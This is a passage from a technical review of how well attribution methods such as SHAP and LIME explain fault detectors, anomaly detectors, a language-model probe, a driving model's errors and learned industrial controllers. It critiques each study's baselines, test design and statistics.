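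The rates are also hard to judge because the study doesn't compare them with those of random rankings. The researchers varied the number of inputs, and a random ranking does well when there are few. With two right inputs, it would place at least one in the top three 90% of the time if there were five inputs in total, but only 27% of the time if there were 21. In the rendezvous scenarios, the detector had between 0 and 19 surplus inputs. If each number of surplus inputs was equally common, a random ranking would succeed for about 56% of wheel faults and about two-thirds of thruster faults, which have three right inputs. SHAP's 82% with a fixed start is well above that, but the 60% and 64% with a random start may be no better than chance.

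The study also divided the flights by difficulty, based on three complications: an actuator that kept at least half its effectiveness, a fault that began at 250 seconds or later, and a detector with ten or more inputs. Easy flights had at most one of these, medium flights had two, and hard flights had all three. The next table gives the average cosine similarities and the detector's F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

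| Scenario | Difficulty | LIME | SHAP | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slewing | Easy | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Slewing | Medium | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | Easy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | Medium | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | Hard | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Rendezvous, random start | Easy | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Rendezvous, random start | Medium | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
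| Rendezvous, random start | Hard | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

SHAP and the detector both did better in the fixed-start rendezvous than in slewing, although slewing is the simpler task. LIME did best in slewing. Narayan and Martin conclude that SHAP follows the model more faithfully and that LIME is sensitive to local instabilities. LIME also did worse when the fault began later in the flight (a correlation of −0.27), while SHAP's performance hardly changed (−0.03).

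The link with the detector's performance exposes a problem with the test. The researchers know which part of the spacecraft they broke, but not which inputs the forest used to detect the fault. With a fixed start, for example, healthy flights follow similar paths, so the forest might recognise some faults because the spacecraft is off its usual course. An accurate attribution would then attribute the detection to position and receive a low score. A low score can therefore mean either that the attribution misdescribed the detector or that the detector relied on something other than the faulty part. To distinguish these cases, the researchers could replace the forest with a hand-written rule whose inputs they know.

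Cosine similarity fell as the number of inputs rose, which Narayan and Martin attribute to redundant information. Part of the fall comes from how cosine similarity is calculated. If a method gave every input the same score, its similarity to the ideal answer for a wheel fault would fall from 0.95 with only the two right inputs to 0.29 with all 21. The detector also did worse with more inputs, so we can't tell from the study how much of the decline comes from the attribution methods.

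### Commanded and applied torque

A healthy wheel delivers the torque that the software commands, while a faulty one delivers less, so the fault is visible only in the difference between commanded and applied torque. For example, an applied torque of 0.25 is normal if the command was 0.25 but suggests a fault if the command was 1. Neither reading is abnormal by itself, so there is no obvious way to divide the attribution between them.

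Suppose a detector outputs the size of the difference between the commanded torque and the torque the wheel applies. If the software commands a torque of 1 and the wheel applies 0.25, the output is 0.75. The following table gives the exact Shapley values for this output with two reference records: a wheel at rest and a healthy wheel given the same command.

| Reference (commanded, applied) | Neither known | Only commanded known | Only applied known | Both known | Share of commanded | Share of applied |
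|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The command receives all the attribution with the first record and none with the second. Both explanations correctly describe the same detector, but measured against the study's ideal answer, the first would score 0.45 and the second 0.89.

Narayan and Martin also tried a stricter definition of the ideal answer, which counts only the faulty component as correct, since that is what an operator most wants to find. On this measure, the first explanation would score 0 and the second 1. For the same attributions, LIME's average in the study fell from 0.67 to 0.48 and SHAP's from 0.71 to 0.54. SHAP scored slightly higher than LIME under both definitions.

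Research on correlated inputs suggests that better estimation would not remove this ambiguity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups can. In the wheel example, an auditor who treats the two torque readings as one input gets a share of 0.75 with either reference record. The operator then knows which wheel to inspect, and that is usually enough.

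Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two inputs carry the same information, no attribution ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the order of the two amounts to a coin flip. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, though they verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean. The result would apply most directly to a detector trained on healthy flights, in which the commanded and applied torques match.

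TreeSHAP can also compute scores for pairs of inputs, which are another option when a fault shows up only in the difference between two signals. Narayan and Martin plotted these pair scores for one flight with an x-axis thruster fault. The scores were slightly elevated for the thruster commands paired with the applied force on that axis, as one would expect if the forest compared them. The plot also showed a link between sideways position and x-axis thrust, which matches the physics of orbital drift. One flight is not enough to show that pair scores identify faults more reliably than scores for single inputs.

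### Faults and detections the study left out

The test was easier than real fault diagnosis because, within each run, the training and test faults affected the same type of actuator on the same axis. For example, a forest trained only on x-axis wheel faults was tested on another x-axis wheel fault. It didn't need to distinguish between components, and a fixed list of its most important inputs might have scored as well as a separate explanation of each flight. In practice, operators don't know which component will fail next. A harder test would train one detector on faults in every actuator and check whether the explanations change with the component that fails.

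The researchers explained only correct detections. In the hard flights with random starts, the detector's F1 score was 0.23. If precision and recall were equal, it missed 77% of the faulty moments and 77% of its alarms were false. An auditor most needs to understand these errors. Because the faults were planted, the researchers knew the spacecraft's true state at every moment and could have used loss attribution to examine the misses and false alarms too.

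Averaging the attributions over all the correct detections in a flight may also have made the methods look better than they would in use, because it partly cancels out random variation. An operator who has to respond to the first alarm sees only the attribution for that moment, not an average.

The study describes the version of TreeSHAP that follows the trees' branches. Its results may not carry over to KernelSHAP, which an auditor would have to use on a vendor's closed detector. Narayan and Martin acknowledge that the detector was simple and suggest testing neural networks next.

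With 1,000 test flights per scenario, the reported rates have a sampling error of only about three percentage points either way. That margin applies to other flights from the same simulator, but not to flights with gradually rising wheel friction, two faults at once, or a sensor that misreports the torque of a healthy wheel.

### Known attacks on industrial plants

Security researchers run similar tests because attackers can damage a plant by manipulating its sensors or actuators. An anomaly detector may flag an anomaly without identifying the manipulated device. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) examined whether attribution methods can find it.

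Fung and colleagues generated more than 200 attacks on a simulated chemical plant, adapted eight attribution methods and used three types of neural network as detectors. They also analysed which properties of an attack affected the accuracy of the attributions. Their study used more methods and more complex detectors than the spacecraft study, and it went through peer review at a security conference.

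A real plant is an even harder test, because its readings include noise and delayed effects that a simulator may leave out. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) used data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. For each of 24 attacks, one table compares the method's three highest-ranked devices with those the attackers manipulated. These three included all the manipulated devices in seven attacks, some in another seven, and none in the remaining ten.

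Those ten failures may not all be due to the attribution method, since the table doesn't show whether the anomaly detector flagged the attacks. In a plant, symptoms can also appear far from the device that caused them. If an attacker closes a valve, the water level in a downstream tank may become abnormal first, and an accurate explanation of the alarm would point to the tank.

### Why a passed test may not carry over to another model

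A method that passed all these tests could still fail on another detector. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model's behaviour (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024).

The proof rests on two properties of the attribution method and one of the models:

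1. The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output minus the reference average.
2. The method is linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
3. The class of models is moderately rich, so it includes functions that can bend up or down near a case without changing their output there or their reference average. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

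The problem appears even in a detector that estimates the probability of a fault from vibration alone. Suppose its output is 0.8 for the current reading and averages 0.3 over the reference data. Completeness then requires vibration's attribution score to be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Suppose two such detectors have the same output at the current reading and the same reference average, so vibration gets a score of 0.5 in both. If vibration increases further, Detector A's output keeps rising. Detector B's output peaks at the current reading and falls beyond it, perhaps because the training data contained no machines that vibrated harder. An auditor who uses only these scores to judge whether more vibration would raise the output has to give the same answer for both detectors, and will be wrong about one.

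The auditor could also answer at random, saying "yes" with probability $p$. They would then be right about Detector A with probability $p$ and about Detector B with probability $1-p$. These are the answer's sensitivity (the share of true "yes" cases it gets right) and specificity (the share of true "no" cases it gets right). They add up to 1, as they do for any guess that ignores the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for complete and linear methods, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher sum across the whole class of models. Linearity lets them extend the argument to models with many inputs.

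The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP usually performs at chance. For a plain linear model, the direction of an effect follows from the score and whether the input is above or below its average. The theorem also concerns what the model would do if an input changed, not which spacecraft component is broken, so SHAP's 82% doesn't contradict it. LIME falls outside the theorem because its coefficients don't have to add up to the output, although Bilodeau and colleagues included it in their experiments.

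An auditor cannot tell from a list of scores whether the detector behaves more like A or like B. Success on 1,000 simulated flights is evidence about detectors that resemble the tested forests, but a neural network trained on the same flights could behave differently on inputs that fall between its training cases.

*Sum-of-Parts* describes its result as more pessimistic than that of Bilodeau and colleagues because it requires only a simple function, whereas theirs assumes models with many bends. The two results also concern different failures. Combining the torque readings would not solve the single-input example, which has no correlated inputs to group.

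### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose that auditors decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model to find out. An auditor can tell Detector A from Detector B by raising the vibration reading slightly and checking whether the output rises. This test works because it uses outputs that the attribution score does not contain.

An operator might ask whether an alarm on the spacecraft would have cleared if the x-axis wheel had delivered its commanded torque. To check, the auditor sets the applied torque equal to the command, leaves the other readings unchanged and runs the detector once. If the alarm persists, the difference between commanded and applied torque was not necessary for it, regardless of the attribution scores for those two readings.

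Testing a range of conditions takes more runs. To check whether the alarm depends on the spacecraft's position, the auditor can draw 300 random positions from the approach path, put each into the record and run the detector. If the alarm stays on every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such positions would switch it off, because $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. This takes 300 runs, compared with the 200,000 in the earlier KernelSHAP estimate.

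The answer holds only for the positions the auditor sampled, and a position far outside the approach path could still clear the alarm. Some sampled positions may conflict with the recorded velocity, so the auditor has to decide whether such combinations matter. The same decision arises for absent inputs in a Shapley calculation. Unlike an attribution score, however, the result comes with a stated question and margin of error.

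Direct queries are less useful when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. With 21 inputs there are 210 pairs, and each pair could interact in many ways. Attribution can suggest which inputs to test first. DeGrave and colleagues used attribution before direct queries with the chest X-rays.

### Agreement between methods

Auditors who have no planted faults to check against sometimes apply several attribution methods and trust the inputs on which the methods agree. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, proposed combining the methods' scores into one. They generated 45 artificial datasets in which they knew how much each input contributed to the outcome, trained several types of model, and scored the inputs with permutation importance, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They then merged the scores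 by averaging, by majority vote on each input's rank, and in several other ways.

Overall, combining the scores reduced the error in the estimated importances by about 15%. Majority vote did best on average, but in datasets where only 20% of the inputs mattered, its average error was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for SHAP alone. Rengasamy and colleagues acknowledge that combining scores protects against the worst method but also dilutes the best one. They also recommend that engineers investigate the reasons when all the methods disagree in a safety-critical system.

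The test checked scores combined from several models against each input's known role in generating the data. An audit of one component needs to establish each input's role in that component's model, and a hospital or spacecraft operator runs only one of the models. The method also assumes that engineers have already removed strongly correlated inputs, which would mean discarding either the commanded or the applied torque.

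Averaging helps most when the methods make independent errors. If $N$ methods each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Averaging three methods cuts the variance by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging does not reduce an error that all three share, such as one caused by a bad choice of reference data.

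Attribution methods are likely to share errors because many of them share design choices. Sarpong and Commey classify the methods by five such choices: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the case, the way inputs are altered, and the rule that makes the scores add up. Methods with similar choices will tend to agree, whether or not those choices suit the auditor's question.

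Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared the agreement between attribution methods with the results of direct interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the language model's internal activity into 32,768 features. Most of these features are zero for any one text. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to judge from a subset of the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They then scored 116 features with three attribution methods.

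They then raised the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives the probe's rank correlations. The first column of results compares the scores with the measured effects by size, and the second compares them by direction.

| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
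| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Only the two figures of 0.28 in the table remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor who relied on agreement between the methods would have been far too confident about which features influenced GPT-2, and would have learned nothing about the direction of their influence.

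The comparison is a harder test of the attribution methods than it appears, because the methods explained the probe while the interventions tested GPT-2. If the probe relied on features that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word, even perfect explanations of the probe would fail to match the intervention results. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know what the scores reveal about the language model. To test whether the scores described the probe correctly, they would also have to change the features and record the probe's own output.

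Agreement between the methods is weak evidence regardless of that choice. All three methods explained the same probe and used baselines from the same 100 sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a linear probe, for which the three formulas are mathematically identical. The methods therefore agreed perfectly on that probe, but their scores still had no significant correlation with the direction of the measured effects.

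In a further test, the researchers edited sentences to create known changes. They either added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. SHAP's AUC for identifying the changed features was 0.79 after an addition but only 0.52, close to guessing, after a deletion. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, each too slight to detect. If other models behave the same way, testing an attribution method on planted faults that add a signal will overestimate its ability to find faults that remove one.

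## Tracing the errors of a driving model under degraded camera images

Auditors can plant faults in a model's input data as well as in the machine it monitors. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) degraded the camera images given to a driving model and tested whether SHAP could trace the changes in its planned path to the degradation. They also compared SHAP's output with the evidence that road-vehicle safety standards require. All the authors work for NVIDIA, which made the driving model and supplied the driving clips.

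### The driving model and the degraded images

The driving model takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a short written reason for it. It was apparently Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) had earlier tested Alpamayo R1 on the same number of clips.

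The later study used 1,996 clips of real driving. The researchers altered the images in seven ways, by making them brighter or darker, adding fog, rain, motion blur or random noise, and blocking part of the sensor's view. They varied the severity of each degradation. Each clip contributed one row of data for the original images and 39 for altered ones, for a total of 79,840 rows.

The quantity they wanted to explain was trajectory deviation. In the earlier study, this is the distance between the path planned from the clean images and the path planned from the degraded images, combined over all 64 points:

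$$\text{deviation}=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert p_t^{\text{clean}}-p_t^{\text{degraded}}\rVert^2}$$

The later study does not define its measure but probably uses the same one. Because the measure is a sum, the deviations it gives are larger than the gap between the two paths. If the paths drift apart steadily, a deviation of 32 m means that they end about 7 m apart. On the same assumption, a deviation of 5 m means that they end only about 1.1 m apart, although Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation above 5 m as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed.

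A large deviation is not necessarily a mistake, because the new plan may be as good as the old one. In the earlier study, darkening the images produced a deviation above 5 m in 51.7% of clips, but the average distance between the plan and the path the car actually drove rose only from 2.00 m to 2.06 m.

### Applying SHAP to an error model

The researchers trained a second model to predict the driving model's error, defined as its deviation from its own plan for the clean images. This error model took a table of inputs that included the severity of the degradation, the shape of the path and the type of scene. The researchers then used TreeSHAP to explain the error model's predictions, and did not apply SHAP to the driving model itself.

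Loss attribution, which the operating-room researchers used, would have divided the error among the driving model's own inputs, but it would be too slow here. Alpamayo R1 needs at least eight seconds per plan on a data-centre graphics processor, so a KernelSHAP explanation with 200,000 runs would take more than 18 days. The explanation would also score patches of the image, and someone would still have to work out that the patches looked foggy. An error model gives faster answers in terms that engineers use, such as "brightness".

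The SHAP scores describe only the error model, which predicted deviations poorly. On clips held out of its training, it explained about 12% of the variation in deviation, so its typical error was only about 6% smaller than if it had always predicted the average. SHAP can divide each prediction exactly among the inputs, but most of the variation in the real deviation remains unexplained.

Averaged over many cases, the highest-ranked input was a general severity score, which records how strong the degradation was but not its type. The researchers also examined individual "silent failures", which they define as cases where the end of the planned path moved by more than 1 m while the model's written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the degradation they had applied among the top five inputs in 52.9% of what they call matched silent failures, but they do not explain how they matched the cases.

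That rate is probably better than chance. The error model seems to have had at least 15 inputs: the general severity score, a severity for each of the seven degradations, and at least seven inputs describing the path and the scene. With that many inputs, a random ranking would put the right degradation in the top five at most a third of the time.

However, the test was easier than a real investigation because the table already listed the severity of each degradation. If each row had only one degradation, an engineer could identify it by finding the nonzero severity. Data from a car on the road does not include labels for problems such as overly bright images.

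### A stop signal with the true trigger ranked eighth

In one silent failure, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed and the researchers had made the images too bright. The deviation was 32.37 m, while three-quarters of the degraded cases had deviations below 14.76 m. Four of the top five inputs in the SHAP ranking described the shape of the path. The severity of the brightness change ranked eighth, below inputs that described the path or the scene.

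If the two runs differed only in brightness, the brightness change must have caused the deviation. The earlier study ruled out other differences by giving both runs the same random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. Several things could explain why SHAP still ranked brightness so low.

One possible explanation for the ranking is that the error model had not learned how brightness affects plans near stop signals, which is plausible given its weak predictions. The choice of reference data could also explain the ranking. The researchers trained the error model only on degraded cases, and if the reference data came from the same cases, SHAP was explaining why this clip deviated more than other degraded clips. The scene may explain that difference, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that approaches to stop signals were among the scenes most sensitive to degradation.

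The inputs describing the path are another possible reason. The paper doesn't say whether they describe the path planned from the clean images, the path planned from the degraded images or the path the car drove. If they describe the path planned from the degraded images, they partly depend on the brightness change, and SHAP could attribute to them a deviation that the brightness change caused.

The other methods did no better on this clip. A causal model that the researchers had fitted to the data had the trigger in its records but detected a later symptom instead. The driving model's written reason did not change, but that is true of every silent failure by definition. To test the written reasons more fairly, the researchers took the 19,461 degraded cases with the largest deviations, whether or not the reason had changed. The reason had changed in 48.4% of them.

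Priyadershi and Frtunikj proposed using such changes as an alarm. In their tests, the alarm caught 64.7% of deviations above 5 m and went off in 10.2% of the remaining cases. But it compares the reasons given for clean and degraded images, and a car in fog has no clean image. They suggest comparing the reasons given for successive images instead, which they have not yet tested.

### Turning three vehicle standards into 19 criteria

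A safety engineer has to show more than which inputs rank highest. Priyadershi and colleagues examined three international standards for road vehicles and AMLAS, the York guidance that the ventilator researchers helped write. The table gives Priyadershi and colleagues' reading of the standards.

| Standard | Subject | What the researchers took from it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Functional safety, or hazards from malfunctioning electronics | The stages of development and testing |
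| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken, as when glare blinds a working camera | The need to identify conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, including unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The need to analyse how a triggering condition leads to an AI error and then to a hazard |

The researchers divided a vehicle's life into seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then rewrote the relevant clauses as 19 criteria that an explanation can meet or fail. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition exposes a weakness in an AI component and the resulting error spreads through the system. The matching criterion requires an explanation to contain "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour".

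They scored six types of explanation on every criterion, with 2 points for meeting it, 1 for partly meeting it and 0 for failing. SHAP gets 0 on the causal-path criterion because its ranked list doesn't show what leads to what. A counterfactual example gets 1 because it suggests one path at a time. A structural causal model gets 2 because it consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for how each effect depends on its causes.

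The scores depend on an explanation's form, not on whether it is correct. A structural causal model would get 2 points for containing arrows even if every arrow were in the wrong place.

Hazard identification has four criteria:

| What the explanation must provide | Source | How the researchers derived it |
|---|---|---|
| A directed chain from cause to effect | ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS | Closely follows the wording |
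| The size of the effect | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Reads a demand to evaluate effects as a demand for numbers |
| Control for confounding, in which a common cause makes two things vary together | ISO/PAS 8800 | Generalises from a table that lists Bayesian networks as a technique |
| A list of triggering conditions | ISO 21448 | Closely follows the wording |

The structural causal model met all four criteria and scored 8 out of 8. The best method outside the causal group, counterfactual examples, scored 3. The researchers divide the difference by the maximum score:

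$$\frac{8-3}{8}=62.5\%$$

They call causal methods necessary at any stage where this gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also met that threshold, each with a gap of 50%. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages, and SHAP was acceptable for setting safety requirements and verifying the model.

The result depends on how the researchers read the standards. They took "causal" to require evidence about what happens when someone changes a variable, whereas engineers often use the word for any well-reasoned account of a failure. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. A causal model is also expected to meet the confounding criterion, because the researchers derived that criterion from an advantage of Bayesian networks, and the standard lists causal Bayesian networks among its techniques.

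The researchers also did all the scoring themselves. They tested whether changing any one score by one point would alter a verdict, and no single change did. For example, if the causal model lost a point on hazard identification, the gap would still be (7 − 3)/8 = 50%. But three such changes together could alter a verdict. If outside reviewers took one point from the causal model on each of two criteria and gave counterfactual examples one more point, the gap would fall to (6 − 4)/8 = 25%, below the threshold.

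The paper passed peer review for a workshop, but that doesn't replace independent scoring. The researchers plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods without seeing the original scores, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters dispute.

### What the fitted causal model missed

The same paper contains evidence against relying on the causal model in practice. The researchers used algorithms to learn its arrows from data, partly by testing which variables remain related when others are held fixed, and repeated this on ten random divisions of the clips. Brightness, darkness and noise had a path to trajectory deviation every time, but fog, rain, motion blur and sensor blockage never appeared in the diagram.

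Relaxing the statistical threshold from 0.01 to the more usual 0.05 added fog to the diagram, but the other three degradations were still missing even at 0.10. The researchers attribute this to the statistical test, which failed to detect these degradations because their effects were smaller and their columns in the table were at least 92% zeros. An engineer who trusted the diagram would have concluded that rain and a blocked sensor do not affect the planned path.

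Simply comparing clean with degraded images showed an effect for all seven degradations. This comparison is an experiment, although the researchers describe it as correlational. They applied the degradations themselves and left the rest of each clip unchanged, so they did not need to infer the direction of cause and effect from the data.

The comparison was also almost certain to show an effect. If deviation is the distance from the plan for the clean images, it is zero for every clean case, and any change in the plan counts as an effect. Comparing each plan with the path the car drove would be more informative. In the earlier study, mild noise increased the average distance from that path by only 0.01 m, which could easily be chance, although it produced a deviation above 5 m in 18.8% of clips.

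The researchers also tested whether the method could identify the degradation from signals further along the chain, without being given the recorded cause. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common degradation (30.8%). This test is the closest to a real crash investigation, in which the vehicle's recorder may show what the car did but not what was wrong with its images.

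Structural causal models nevertheless receive full marks for incident investigation, because the rubric's only criterion is whether they could contain the right kind of answer. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that this is not enough to comply with a standard, and that SHAP can help investigators choose which triggers to investigate first, particularly when the available causal model is weak.

### Whether SHAP describes only associations

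The low scores for SHAP are based on a hierarchy of questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed. The lowest level is about association, such as whether bright images tend to accompany large deviations. The second is about intervention, such as how far the plan would move if someone made the images brighter. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether this plan would have been different if the images had been darker.

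Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP at the lowest level. They argue that it cannot produce $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=x)]$, the average of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to the value $x$. Janzing and colleagues had argued that the marginal version of SHAP does exactly this if $Y$ is the model's output:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The only causal fact involved is that a program's inputs determine its output, so no diagram of the outside world is needed.

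The two positions are compatible once $Y$ is defined. If an engineer raises the brightness severity in the table and reruns the error model, the change in its output is a real effect of an intervention, and marginal SHAP values average such effects. But the images and the car's plan stay the same, so to find the effect on the plan, the engineer has to alter the images and run the driving model. To find the effect on collision risk, the engineer needs a road test or a realistic simulator in which the car follows the plan.

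The claim that SHAP can describe only associations is therefore too broad. SHAP still fails the causal-path criterion because the standard requires an explanation of how a condition on the road leads to a hazard, and SHAP scores for the error model don't provide one.

Janzing and colleagues' argument also covers only marginal Shapley values, and Priyadershi and colleagues do not report whether their TreeSHAP scores were marginal or conditional. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper with Shapley attributions state which version it used.

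In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues accepted the mathematics but objected that marginal scores leave out root causes. In their example, the season affects the temperature, which affects bicycle rentals. If a model predicts rentals from temperature alone, the marginal score for season is zero, even though winter causes the cold. They proposed a version in which setting one input also changes the inputs it affects in the real world.

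The same could happen with the stop signal. Suppose the error model uses only how sharply the planned path bends, and the bend in this clip raises the predicted deviation by 16 m. Suppose also that glare this strong usually bends the path enough to raise the prediction by 12 m.

| Type of Shapley value | Share of glare | Share of bend |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 m | 16 m |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | 6 m | 10 m |
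| Causal, with causes always added before effects | 12 m | 4 m |

In the second row, glare adds 12 m if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 6 m. The marginal version correctly shows that the error model does not use glare. The causal versions also include glare's effect on the bend, which would matter more to an engineer deciding whether to fit a lens hood.

The causal versions require knowing which variables cause which. If something else caused both the glare and the bend, the causal share of glare would be zero, although the data could look the same. In the driving experiment, the researchers know that the degradation came before the plan, but engineers using ordinary road data would have to justify that assumption. Even then, the scores would explain only a model's prediction. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses a structural causal model of a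 real outcome to divide that outcome among its causes.

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) used small simulated systems with known causes to show that an input's TreeSHAP score may not reflect how much changing that input would affect the outcome. TreeSHAP gave a high score to a consequence of the outcome, although changing that consequence would not affect the outcome. It gave a low score to a root cause that acted through another input, although changing the root cause would have had a large effect.

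Flaxman and colleagues then trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate the effect of changing each input. In new simulations, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 in linear systems, but only at 0.74 in one group of systems with hidden common causes. Road data could easily contain such causes. Heavy rain, for example, can both degrade the images and make other drivers brake.

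### Rules for where a model fails

Knowing when to distrust a model can be enough for engineers to add a check or restrict its use, even if they don't know what causes its errors. In *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, Cito, Dillig, Kim and colleagues (2021) developed a method that uses short rules to describe when a model tends to be wrong, and applied it at Facebook. It showed that long crash reports from iPhones and iPads were a major source of one model's errors, which engineers reduced by giving the model additional inputs.

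The original method searched every input for possible rules, which could take more than half an hour. *Leveraging Feature Bias for Scalable Misprediction Explanation of Machine Learning Models* proposed narrowing the search. Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, used an error model to narrow it further:

1. Run the audited model on cases with known outcomes and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
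2. Train a random forest to predict which cases are wrong, and keep the three inputs that matter most to it.
3. Fit a small decision tree to those three inputs, with at most two conditions per rule, and keep the best rule.
4. Set aside the cases that the rule covers and repeat until the rules cover 60% of the errors.

The method is model-agnostic. Eberlein and colleagues chose the three inputs by Gini importance, which measures how well an input helps the forest separate right predictions from wrong ones. They compare it with the alternatives inconsistently, reporting in one place that Gini importance was the most reliable measure in early tests and in another that SHAP did slightly better but took too long.

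One example is a model that predicts whether combining two versions of a Python program will cause a conflict. According to the method, the model was unreliable when both versions changed the same files and there was more than one commit (a saved set of changes), or when more than 23 lines had been added. These rules had a precision of 0.344 and a recall of 0.624, compared with 0.169 and 0.476 for the original method. The time taken fell from about 32 minutes to under two seconds.

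A precision of 0.344 means that about two out of three warnings are false, but the rules can still save reviewers work. If the model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 cases, the rules would flag about 907 cases and catch 312 of the 500 errors. Reviewers would then find 62% of the errors by checking 9% of the cases.

The new method had a significantly higher F1 score than the original on 10 of 11 datasets. The exception was a dataset of 300 heart-failure patients, where one set of rules flagged patients who were over 68, had high creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) or had a follow-up time of at most 132 days. These rules found 87% of the model's errors, but the model had been right about more than half of the patients they flagged.

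Rules have an advantage over the SHAP rankings in the driving study because an auditor can measure how well a rule works on new cases. If a rule flags bright images near stop signals, the auditor can count how many large deviations it catches and how often it gives a false alarm. The car would need its own way to measure brightness to use the rule on the road.

The rules should come from cases the audited model has not seen in training, because a model usually makes fewer and different errors on cases it has learned from. Eberlein and colleagues describe building the rules from a training set and testing them on separate data, but they do not make clear whether the audited model had trained on the same set. They also audited only random forests, so the results may not carry over to a large neural network such as a driving model.

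Their rules are no better than SHAP at identifying causes. Large code changes may be hard to predict because programmers made them in a hurry. If so, splitting a change into smaller ones would keep it from triggering the rule without making the prediction more reliable.

The default settings also need adjusting for safety work. The method chooses rules by a version of the F1 score that can weight precision $P$ and recall $R$ differently:

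$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Eberlein and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding errors. Their 60% target also allows the rules to miss up to 40% of the errors in the data used to build them. If a missed error could injure someone, an auditor would normally choose a $\beta$ above 1 and a higher target, and accept more false alarms.

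## Explaining a learned controller in a compressed-air plant

A learned controller operates machines instead of making predictions, so an auditor has no true outcome to compare each output with. If the controller runs a compressor at 60% and the pressure stays within its limits, 55% might have worked just as well. The controller's actions also change its later inputs. If it produces too much compressed air, it will receive a higher pressure reading a few seconds later. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) points out that early errors can therefore compound over the rest of a run.

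The auditor has to define an error by its consequences, such as a broken limit or wasted energy. Li and colleagues write each limit as a function $g_k(x)$ of the plant's state $x$, which is positive when the plant breaks the limit. For a maximum pressure of 8 bar, $g(x)=p-8$. The worst violation in a run is then

$$V=\max_t\,\max_k\,g_k(x_t)$$

A run with $V\le 0$ is safe, but a single moment with no violation may not be. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that a plant can be within its limits and still be heading for a violation, for example because its machines cannot react fast enough.

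### The compressors and the reward

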